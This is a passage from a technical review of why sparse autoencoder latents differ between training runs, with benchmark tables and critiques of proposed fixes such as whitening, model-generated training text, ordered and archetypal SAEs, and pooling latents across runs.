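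The SAEs also stopped tiling when the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2. This makes sense for ReLU latents, which fire wherever a reading passes a fixed threshold. A threshold that gives a latent a 45-degree arc at distance 1 gives it a 125-degree arc at distance 2 and no arc at distance 0.5, so the latent can't mark out a narrow range of angles. TopK latents compete with one another instead of using a fixed threshold, so varying distances might not stop them from tiling. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether SAEs on real networks use up many latents on manifolds.

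### Activations with few effective dimensions

Activations can also be concentrated in a small part of the space. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that the effective rank of attention outputs in several language models was about 60% of the full dimension, compared with about 90% for feedforward outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, recovering 99% of the attention output's contribution to next-token prediction took 39% of its dimensions, while the residual stream required 97%.

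Wang and colleagues describe the low rank of attention outputs as universal, but their appendix contains exceptions. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the attention output had a higher effective rank (1,122) than the residual stream (990).

SAEs trained on attention outputs had many more dead latents. The table gives the share of dead latents in SAEs with 32,768 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions.

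| Activations | Effective rank | $k = 32$ | $k = 64$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Layer 7, residual | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Layer 15, attention | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| Layer 15, residual | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, attention | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Layer 23, residual | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

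Effective rank can't be the only cause of dead latents. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same rank, but at $k = 32$ nearly half the latents die at layer 15 and hardly any at layer 23.

Low-rank activations can still fit an SAE's assumptions, because they can be sparse sums of distinct directions that all lie in the same 2,500 dimensions. In a space that large, the best match among 32,768 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09, so chance agreement between runs would still be negligible. The difficulty seems to come from the random starting weights, which spread the latents over all 4,096 dimensions.

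Wang and colleagues' remedy supports this explanation. They project the starting directions onto the 768 dimensions with the highest variance and leave the activations and the loss unchanged. At layer 15 with $k = 50$, this reduced the number of dead latents from about 16,100 to 4 and lowered the normalised squared error from 0.334 to 0.317. Projecting onto random subspaces instead made the results worse, so the choice of dimensions mattered. With a million latents, the new starting weights still left many dead. The fall in dead latents from 87% to below 1% reported in the abstract also required a different optimiser. Wang and colleagues say the causal mechanism is unresolved.

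The experiments used up to 15 seeds but compared only dead latents and losses, not the latents themselves. Having fewer dead latents would raise a stability score that counts them, but it is unknown whether the revived latents recur across seeds. The revived latents seem no harder to interpret, because in a blind rating of 50 latents from each kind of SAE, both kinds averaged about 3.5 out of 5.

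### Concepts that one latent cannot isolate

A third kind of mismatch depends on the type of SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* derives which inputs can activate a latent and which concepts the latent can isolate. A ReLU latent fires when $w \cdot x + b > 0$, which is true on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU moves this boundary but keeps it flat, so both types can give a concept its own latent only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK latent fires when its pre-activation is among the $k$ largest, so it can separate concepts that lie at different angles, but $k$ is the same for every concept.

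Suppose three concepts lie along one direction at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. A single ReLU latent can isolate the first or the last but not the middle one. The code still contains the information, because the middle concept is present whenever a latent with its boundary at 1.5 fires and one with its boundary at 2.5 does not. But anyone examining the latents one at a time would miss it.

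Hindupur and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on clusters of points in two dimensions, with each cluster representing a concept. On a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the others, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1. On a cluster nearer the origin that no flat boundary could separate, they never scored above 0.5, the score a latent would get by firing on every point in that cluster and in two others of the same size. TopK latents did only moderately well on both clusters.

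A second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with the clusters spanning 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs could use more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters. The comparison did not include BatchTopK, which might avoid part of the problem because it fixes only the average number of active latents.

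Latents for these clusters should also be unstable. Each cluster is isotropic Gaussian noise within its subspace, so autoencoders trained with different seeds could all recover the same five clusters but represent each with different latents. Hindupur and colleagues did not compare seeds.

They designed an SAE called SpaDE for concepts that differ in dimension or that flat boundaries can't separate. Each latent has a location $W_i$ in activation space, and the code depends on the squared distances to these locations:

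$$z = \text{Sparsemax}(-\lambda\, d(x, W)), \qquad d(x,W)_i = \lVert x - W_i\rVert^2 .$$

Sparsemax turns these numbers into non-negative values that sum to 1, most of them zero. A latent therefore fires only near its location, and the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both clusters in two dimensions. They also scored 1 for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and for some of the ten image classes in the vision model DINOv2.

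The concepts in all these tests exclude one another, which Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A language model's activations usually combine several concepts. Bhalla and colleagues consider activations that are sums of points from two manifolds, where the manifolds lie in perpendicular subspaces and the second stays away from the origin. They prove that locations that cover the sums can't also lie close to the separate manifolds. If each activation combines one of seven days with one of ten colours, SpaDE might need 70 locations, one per combination, while an ordinary SAE needs 17 latents. On Llama, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, while every ordinary SAE compared explained at least 84%.

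### Latents that divide into other latents

Ordinary SAEs can also learn latents for combinations of features, because this makes the code sparser. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give an example with three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can represent each colour and shape separately, so two latents fire for a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can represent each combination, so only one fires. What the latents represent therefore depends on the size of the SAE, even for the same data.

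Canonical units would be unique, complete and indivisible. To test for completeness, Leask and colleagues transferred latents between GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 latents. They counted two latents as counterparts if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Adding a larger SAE's latent that had no counterpart in the smaller SAE usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Adding a latent that did have a counterpart usually made reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. Some of these latents had several counterparts, as a latent for blue squares would if the smaller SAE had separate latents for blue and for squares.

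The threshold affects what counts as a counterpart. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and equally strong, their combination has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just enough to match both. A combination of three such features has a cosine of 0.58 with each and matches none of them, although it contains no new direction. Likewise, when researchers compare seeds using many-to-one matching, a latent for "blue" would count as stable even if the other run had only a latent for blue squares.

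Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are indivisible by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This split is weak evidence by itself, because an SAE produces a decomposition for any set of vectors. The parts also resembled the latents of smaller SAEs trained directly on the activations, which is better evidence. However, these three parts would describe Max Planck equally well, so a meaningful decomposition can still be incomplete.

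Leask and colleagues conclude that larger SAEs are unlikely to lead to canonical units, and they are uncertain whether such units exist. They recommend choosing an SAE's size to suit the task. If no size is privileged, a stability score describes how reliably latents recur at one level of detail, and an SAE of a different size may have other latents that recur just as reliably.

### Missing features or several descriptions

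Two runs may learn different latents because the activations contain no features for the unmatched latents to represent, or because the runs describe the same structure in different ways. A mismatch alone therefore does not show that the features are absent. For example, the circle of weekdays exists in the activations and influences the model's output, whatever latents an SAE learns for it.

The second interpretation also needs evidence from outside the SAE. An equal loss shows only that two decompositions reconstruct the activations equally well, not that they are what Bhalla and colleagues call "different but equally valid decompositions". Isotropic noise has infinitely many equally good dictionaries, and none of them describes anything. In the weekday example, a model might not use either run's groups of days. The disagreement is harmless there because researchers can identify the circle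 directly and show that moving along it changes the model's predictions.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents in GPT-2 occupied a similar subspace in every run. Different descriptions of one structure would produce this result, but noise concentrated in certain directions could also produce it. Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the activations would be a useful control.

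Mismatches between activations and SAEs are well established where researchers built the geometry themselves, and plausible for a few concepts in Llama. It is unknown how much of the instability in trained networks these mismatches cause, because the experiments compare SAE types, sizes or starting weights, not the latents that different seeds learn. In GPT-2, typical unstable latents fired on fragments of words, which don't look like parts of a smooth curve. Different groupings of rare tokens explain these latents at least as well as a mismatch does.

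One could measure how much curved concepts contribute to instability by training sparse autoencoders with many seeds on the same layer of Llama. If they contribute a lot, latents that fire on days, colours and years should reappear across seeds less often than equally frequent latents for concepts with a single direction. The comparison would need several cosine thresholds, because at 0.7 a curve finely tiled by latents would look stable.

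## Attempts to make latents more stable

Layers and networks differ in many ways at once, so comparing them rarely shows what makes latents unstable. Researchers can instead change one suspected cause and check whether different training runs produce more similar latents. Some interventions change the activations the SAE learns from, and others change only the SAE.

### Whitening the activations

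Minimising squared error puts little pressure on an SAE to be accurate in directions where the activations barely vary. If the activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, missing a tenth of the variance along the first adds 10 to the loss, while ignoring the second completely adds only 1. Gerasimov and colleagues suspected that these neglected directions are a source of instability, because the unstable latents they found contributed little to reconstruction.

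Whitening gives every direction the same variance. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, subtract the mean $\mu$, rotate the activations onto their principal components and divide each component by its standard deviation:

$$\tilde{x} = \Lambda^{-1/2}E^\top(x-\mu) .$$

The columns of $E$ are the principal components, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ contains their variances. The SAE encodes and decodes $\tilde{x}$, and a fixed matrix converts its output back to the original scale.

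Sarawatula and Klindt compute the reconstruction error after this conversion, so whitening does not give low-variance directions more weight in the loss. The first axis in the example still has 100 times as much weight as the second. But whitening can affect which latents an SAE learns, because it changes the encoder's input and the scale on which latents compete or incur a sparsity penalty.

Their argument for whitening is based on a simulation with two sparse features in two dimensions. They tried about a million dictionaries and measured how sparse their codes were. Without whitening, the dictionaries with the sparsest codes differed from the true one, but after whitening they were close to it. They infer that whitening makes training less sensitive to the starting weights. However, the simulation involves no training, and there is no superposition with only two features in two dimensions.

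They also trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B and tested them with SAEBench, a standard set of benchmarks. Probing measures how well single latents detect given concepts. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) switches off latents for an irrelevant property, such as gender, and checks whether a classifier for another property, such as profession, stops relying on the irrelevant one. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off latents for one class and checks whether this harms the classifier for that class but not the classifiers for other classes.

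| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.813 | 0.757 | 0.176 | 0.021 |
| ReLU, whitened | 0.772 | 0.812 | 0.271 | 0.098 |
| TopK | 0.837 | 0.754 | 0.311 | 0.141 |
| TopK, whitened | 0.794 | 0.809 | 0.304 | 0.152 |

Whitening improved probing for both ReLU and TopK SAEs and slightly reduced explained variance. Sarawatula and Klindt also highlight a 372% improvement in TPP for ReLU SAEs, but the score before whitening was only 0.021. Even with whitening, ReLU SAEs did worse on SCR and TPP than TopK SAEs did without it. Whitening made no significant difference to the TopK SAEs on these two tests. Sarawatula and Klindt did not compare dictionaries from different seeds, so their results show whether whitening makes latents more useful, but not whether it makes them more stable.

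Gerasimov and colleagues did measure stability, using a graded version of whitening that changes the loss. If $r$ is the reconstruction error and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations, their loss is

$$r^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-\alpha}\,r ,$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the weights finite in directions with almost no variance. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the usual squared error. With $\alpha = 1$ and a small $\lambda$, the loss is the squared error on whitened activations. In the example, ignoring the first axis costs 100 times as much as ignoring the second when $\alpha = 0$, ten times as much when $\alpha = 0.5$, and the same when $\alpha = 1$.

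Raising $\alpha$ reduced the share of unstable latents in TopK SAEs on GPT-2 but substantially lowered explained variance. The paper shows both effects only in a graph. The lower explained variance is unsurprising, because the SAE no longer minimises the error used to calculate it. The lower instability supports the idea that some of the differences between runs lie in directions to which the usual loss gives little weight.

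The scale used to compare latents could also have contributed to this result. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but if whitening divides their first coordinate by 10, they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Two SAEs trained with the whitened loss could thus learn latents that differ completely after whitening but match on the original scale, where Gerasimov and colleagues presumably compared them. Comparing whitened directions would avoid this problem. It would also show whether latents match for reasons other than uneven variance, since whitened activations have the same variance in every direction.

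### Text written by the model itself

The text used to produce the activations could also cause instability. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suggest that runs disagree because researchers train SAEs on text unlike anything the model learned to handle. To avoid this, they had each model generate the SAE training text itself, starting from only the beginning-of-sequence token. They trained TopK SAEs on the activations from this text with two seeds and counted shared latents using one-to-one matching at a threshold of 0.7.

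The first comparison used instruction datasets, which consist of tasks and answers. The Pythia models had no special training on such text. The table gives the share of latents common to both runs.

| Training text | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

On the larger model, the model's own text did clearly better than all three instruction datasets. On the smaller one, it beat only FLAN by a meaningful margin. Its lead over the other two was at most 16 of 14,336 latents, and each figure comes from a single pair of runs.

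The share was also higher when the SAEs learned from their own model's text than from the other model's. It fell from 29.1% to 22.9% when the SAEs on Pythia-2.8B learned from text by Pythia-1.4B, and from 71.5% to 68.9% when the SAEs on Pythia-1.4B learned from text by Pythia-2.8B. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because both models had learned from the same data and both texts were machine-written.

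However, ordinary web text was usually better than the model's own text. The next table also gives the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the SAE's weights.

| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% | 3 |
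| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% | 0.6 |

Training on The Pile gave higher agreement than training on the generated text for all five models, and training on FineWeb did so for all but GPT-2. Cho and colleagues think web text is varied enough to cover what the models can do, while the generated text is too narrow. It contains over 93% of each model's vocabulary, but the first tokens of its passages cover less than 22%.

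The variety of the text, rather than its unfamiliarity to the model, could explain much of the pattern. Theory requires features to occur in many different combinations, and web text probably offers more of these than generated text or a set of instructions. But variety does not obviously explain why each Pythia model did better on its own text than on the other's. Training SAEs for Pythia on The Pile, Pythia's own training data, would be a direct test, but Cho and colleagues do not report agreement for this case.

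Agreement differs much more between models than between texts. It is lowest for the SAEs with the lowest learning rates, including those on Pythia-2.8B (a rate of 1). These SAEs also trained on only 100 million tokens, or 150 million for Llama 3.1 8B. On Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues saw agreement rise severalfold between 50 million and a billion tokens, so many of these SAEs had probably not converged. The choice of text may therefore have affected how quickly runs converge more than how well they would eventually agree.

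Cho and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE latents or reconstructions. In 12 of 18 cases, the best results came from SAEs trained on generated text. In five of seven models, these SAEs also had fewer latents that fire on more than a tenth of random token sequences. Both results favour generated text, but web text gave more stable latents, so the three measures do not always improve together. The study did not assess whether individual latents are interpretable.

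### Restricting the dictionary

Changing the SAE instead of the activations can reduce the number of dictionaries that training might produce. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) does this by tying the decoder to the data. Each decoder vector must be a weighted average of activations $a_j$:

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j, \qquad w_{ij}\ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij}=1 .$$

The vector therefore lies in the convex hull of the activations, the smallest convex region that contains them all. The rest of the SAE can be of any type, such as TopK or JumpReLU.

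Fel and colleagues found that, in vision models, small changes to the dataset could considerably alter an ordinary SAE's dictionary. Older dictionary learning methods were more stable but reconstructed the activations less well. The archetypal constraint made SAEs more stable.

How restrictive this constraint is depends on where the activations lie. If they are centred on zero and vary in every dimension, zero is inside the hull, so the hull contains at least a short vector in every direction. The constraint then limits only the length of decoder vectors, allowing longer ones in directions where the activations extend further. It excludes many directions if zero lies outside the hull, or if the averages can use only a few representative activations.

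The method has not transferred easily to language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations but could not get competitive reconstruction, so they left it out of their comparison. They give no figures, and it is unclear from their attempt whether the constraint works poorly on text or just needs different settings.

Wang and colleagues, whose recovery theorem lacks a condition on how features combine, give the latents a fixed order. Their SAE has to reconstruct the activation from the first latent in the dictionary alone, from the first two, and so on. If $\hat{x}_{\le\ell}$ is the reconstruction from the first $\ell$ latents, the loss is

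$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell p(\ell)\,\lVert x-\hat{x}_{\le\ell}\rVert^2 ,$$

where $p(\ell)$ sets the weight of each length. Matryoshka SAEs use the same idea with only a few lengths, so the order of latents within each group remains arbitrary.

An ordered loss can raise measured stability by favouring particular directions. Fixing the order alone does not raise it, because matching ignores a latent's position in the dictionary. For example, if activations have a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along another, an autoencoder with two latents that can take negative values can reconstruct them perfectly using any two perpendicular directions. The ordered loss also includes the error left by the first latent alone, which is 1 if that latent follows the high-variance axis and 2.5 if it lies at 45 degrees to it, so the best solution is unique up to sign.

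Wang and colleagues tested this on synthetic activations with 100 features in 80 dimensions. Five features were active at a time, and some were much more frequent than others. The table gives average cosine similarities after one-to-one matching, based on ten seeds.

| SAE | Between runs | With true directions | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.0257 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.0339 |
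| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.531 | 0.480 | 0.0309 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.0073 |

The ordered SAE improved recovery of the true directions much more than agreement between runs. If the errors of two runs are unrelated, the similarity between the runs should be roughly the square of their similarity to the true directions. The ordered SAE's similarity to the true directions was 0.814, which predicts a similarity of 0.66 between runs, and Wang and colleagues measured 0.66. The standard SAE's was 0.479, which predicts only 0.23, but the runs agreed at 0.572. Chance explains some of the extra agreement, since the best match among 100 random directions in 80 dimensions would reach about 0.28 on average. The rest suggests that the standard runs had learned many of the same wrong directions.

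The gain may depend on the training procedure, in which Wang and colleagues froze the latents one after another. In a second synthetic experiment, based on the one by Song and colleagues, the ordered SAE was about as consistent as the alternatives and had a higher error.

Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, without freezing any latents. The ordered SAEs learned latents in a more consistent order than Matryoshka SAEs but were less stable on average. They were more stable only among the earliest latents, and fell behind Matryoshka SAEs with random groups somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. Results on Pythia-70M followed a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues compared SAEs with similar reconstruction losses, because the ordered SAEs otherwise reconstructed slightly worse. They measured order and stability, but not interpretability.

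### Signed codes and a stronger encoder

After their synthetic experiment, Nelson and colleagues made the same three changes to TopK SAEs on layer 12 of Pythia-160M and on the vision model DINOv2. They allowed negative latent values, then added the aRIP penalty on overlapping directions, and finally switched to the multistep encoder.

All the SAEs again had 4,096 latents, with 40 active at a time. The table uses the same measures as the one for synthetic data.

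| Activations | SAE | Squared error | Dictionary cosine | Code overlap | Overlap with matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Pythia-160M | Signed TopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | Signed, with aRIP penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia-160M | Signed multistep, with aRIP penalty | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |
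| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
| DINOv2 | Signed TopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 |
| DINOv2 | Signed, with aRIP penalty | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 |
| DINOv2 | Signed multistep, with aRIP penalty | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 |

Signed codes made the SAEs on Pythia considerably more stable. Code overlap rose from 0.398 to 0.631, so two runs shared about 31 of their 40 active latents instead of 23. On DINOv2, the dictionaries also became more similar, but code overlap hardly changed.

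Signed codes probably improve stability on Pythia and DINOv2 for a different reason than on synthetic data. On synthetic data, they made up for a shortage of latents and the reconstruction error fell as stability rose, but on Pythia and DINOv2 the error rose slightly. A shortage of latents for opposite directions therefore does not seem to be the main reason standard TopK SAEs are unstable on these networks.

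The overlap penalty tests one of the conditions in Nelson and colleagues' theorem. It made the directions that could be active together more nearly perpendicular and, as the theory suggests, made codes from matching pursuit more consistent. The SAE's own codes became less consistent on Pythia and more consistent on DINOv2, and the dictionaries became slightly less similar on both.

The multistep encoder had the lowest error on both networks but also the least similar dictionaries and the lowest code overlap. On independent synthetic features, runs had disagreed mainly because the encoder was weak. On real activations, a stronger encoder found better reconstructions, but they differed between runs. Replacing the SAE's encoder with matching pursuit also lowered code overlap in every row of the table, though on synthetic data it had raised overlap or left it unchanged.

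According to the abstract, the changes produce two versions of the SAE with lower error and better stability. On these networks, neither version improves on TopK in error, dictionary cosine and code overlap all at once. The version without the multistep encoder is more stable but reconstructs worse, and the version with it reconstructs better but is less stable. Nelson and colleagues also computed the distance between the latent values of two runs relative to the length of the codes, and on Pythia this measure is more favourable. It was 0.492 for TopK and 0.297 for the multistep version, which suggests that the multistep runs disagreed mostly about latents with small values. On DINOv2, the two distances were almost equal.

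Nelson and colleagues ran SAEBench on the Pythia SAEs but did not score explanations. The signed TopK SAE had the most stable dictionary, but it did slightly worse than standard TopK on probing (0.906 against 0.909) and clearly worse on SCR (0.330 against 0.381) and TPP (0.031 against 0.043). They note that SCR may favour standard TopK, because the test sets latents to zero, and zero has a clearer meaning when latents cannot be negative. Even so, nothing in these results suggests that the more stable latents were more useful.

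### Pooling latents from many runs

Gerasimov and colleagues also tried combining the latents of many runs. They pooled the decoder directions of independently trained SAEs, adding each direction unless its cosine similarity to one already in the pool was at least 0.7. They then estimated how often each direction in the pool reappeared across the runs, built a new SAE from the 16,384 most recurrent ones, and trained it for another 2 million tokens, compared with a billion for each original run.

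The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the least recurrent directions did worse than one trained from random weights for the same 2 million tokens. A modest number of source runs was enough to produce a dictionary with few unstable latents.

Some of this improvement follows from the selection itself. Only about half of the latents in a typical run on this layer are stable, and they are largely the same in every run, so the pool contains around 8,000 distinct stable latents. The new dictionary is twice that size, so about half of it consists of directions that recur less often. In Gerasimov and colleagues' example, the least recurrent direction selected had a reappearance probability of about 0.3, well above the 0.05 cut-off for an unstable latent. That dictionary therefore contained no unstable latents before the additional training.

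During that training, some latents moved towards directions that recur less often. This suggests that the loss does not always favour stable directions, even when an SAE starts from them. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that less stable directions can help reconstruction and are not just random artefacts. It is unclear how far the latents would drift with longer training. If the drift continued for long, the stability of a pooled SAE would depend on stopping training early.

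Gerasimov and colleagues compared the pooled SAE with a standard one on SAEBench:

| Test | Standard | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automatic interpretability, mean | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| SCR | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| TPP | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The differences are small and have no error bars, so the safest reading is that pooling did little harm. The interpretability scores are also hard to judge, because if they come from the same lenient detection test as in the main experiment, always answering "yes" would score 0.86, more than either average. Still, of the interventions tried on language models here, only pooling has both a stability measurement and an automatic interpretability score.

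Pooling can avoid the usual trade-off between stability and reconstruction because it draws on several training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this does not show a single run could avoid it too. A stricter test would be to build two pools from separate sets of runs and compare the resulting SAEs after training. If they matched much better than two ordinary SAEs do, pooling would have made the whole procedure more reproducible.

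### When a constraint forces agreement

A constraint can make latents more stable without bringing them closer to the network's features. It can guide training towards directions that the data support, but it can also lead different runs to similar latents by ruling out the alternatives.

An extreme constraint would be to give every run the same frozen random decoder directions. The dictionaries would be identical, and so perfectly stable, although no run had learned any of its directions. The latents might also have good descriptions, since Korznikov and colleagues found high automatic interpretability scores for SAEs with frozen random decoders. An intervention could therefore raise both stability and interpretability without bringing the dictionary any closer to the network's features.

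The ordered loss could have a similar effect on data without features. The argument in the example with variances of 4 and 1 uses only the variances, so it also applies to Gaussian noise. Every run would choose the same two axes, even though such noise is not a sparse sum of distinct directions. These axes describe the noise's covariance rather than concepts that occur in only some inputs.

Pooling has a different weakness, because it ranks directions only by how often they recur. If the loss leads every run to merge the same two features, the merged direction will be among the first selected. A true feature that only a few runs find will rank low. Pooling could miss the latents for zinc-binding amino acids in Boltz-1 for this reason.

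Synthetic data can show whether a constraint helps SAEs find the true directions. In Wang and colleagues' first experiment, the ordered SAE matched the true directions much better than the standard SAE did. For a language model, where the true directions are unknown, one could also train SAEs with the constraint on activations from a randomised version of the network and on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the trained network's activations. If the constraint raised stability as much in these controls as on the trained network, it would probably be forcing the SAEs to agree. A larger rise on the trained network would suggest that the constraint helps SAEs find structure created by the network's training.
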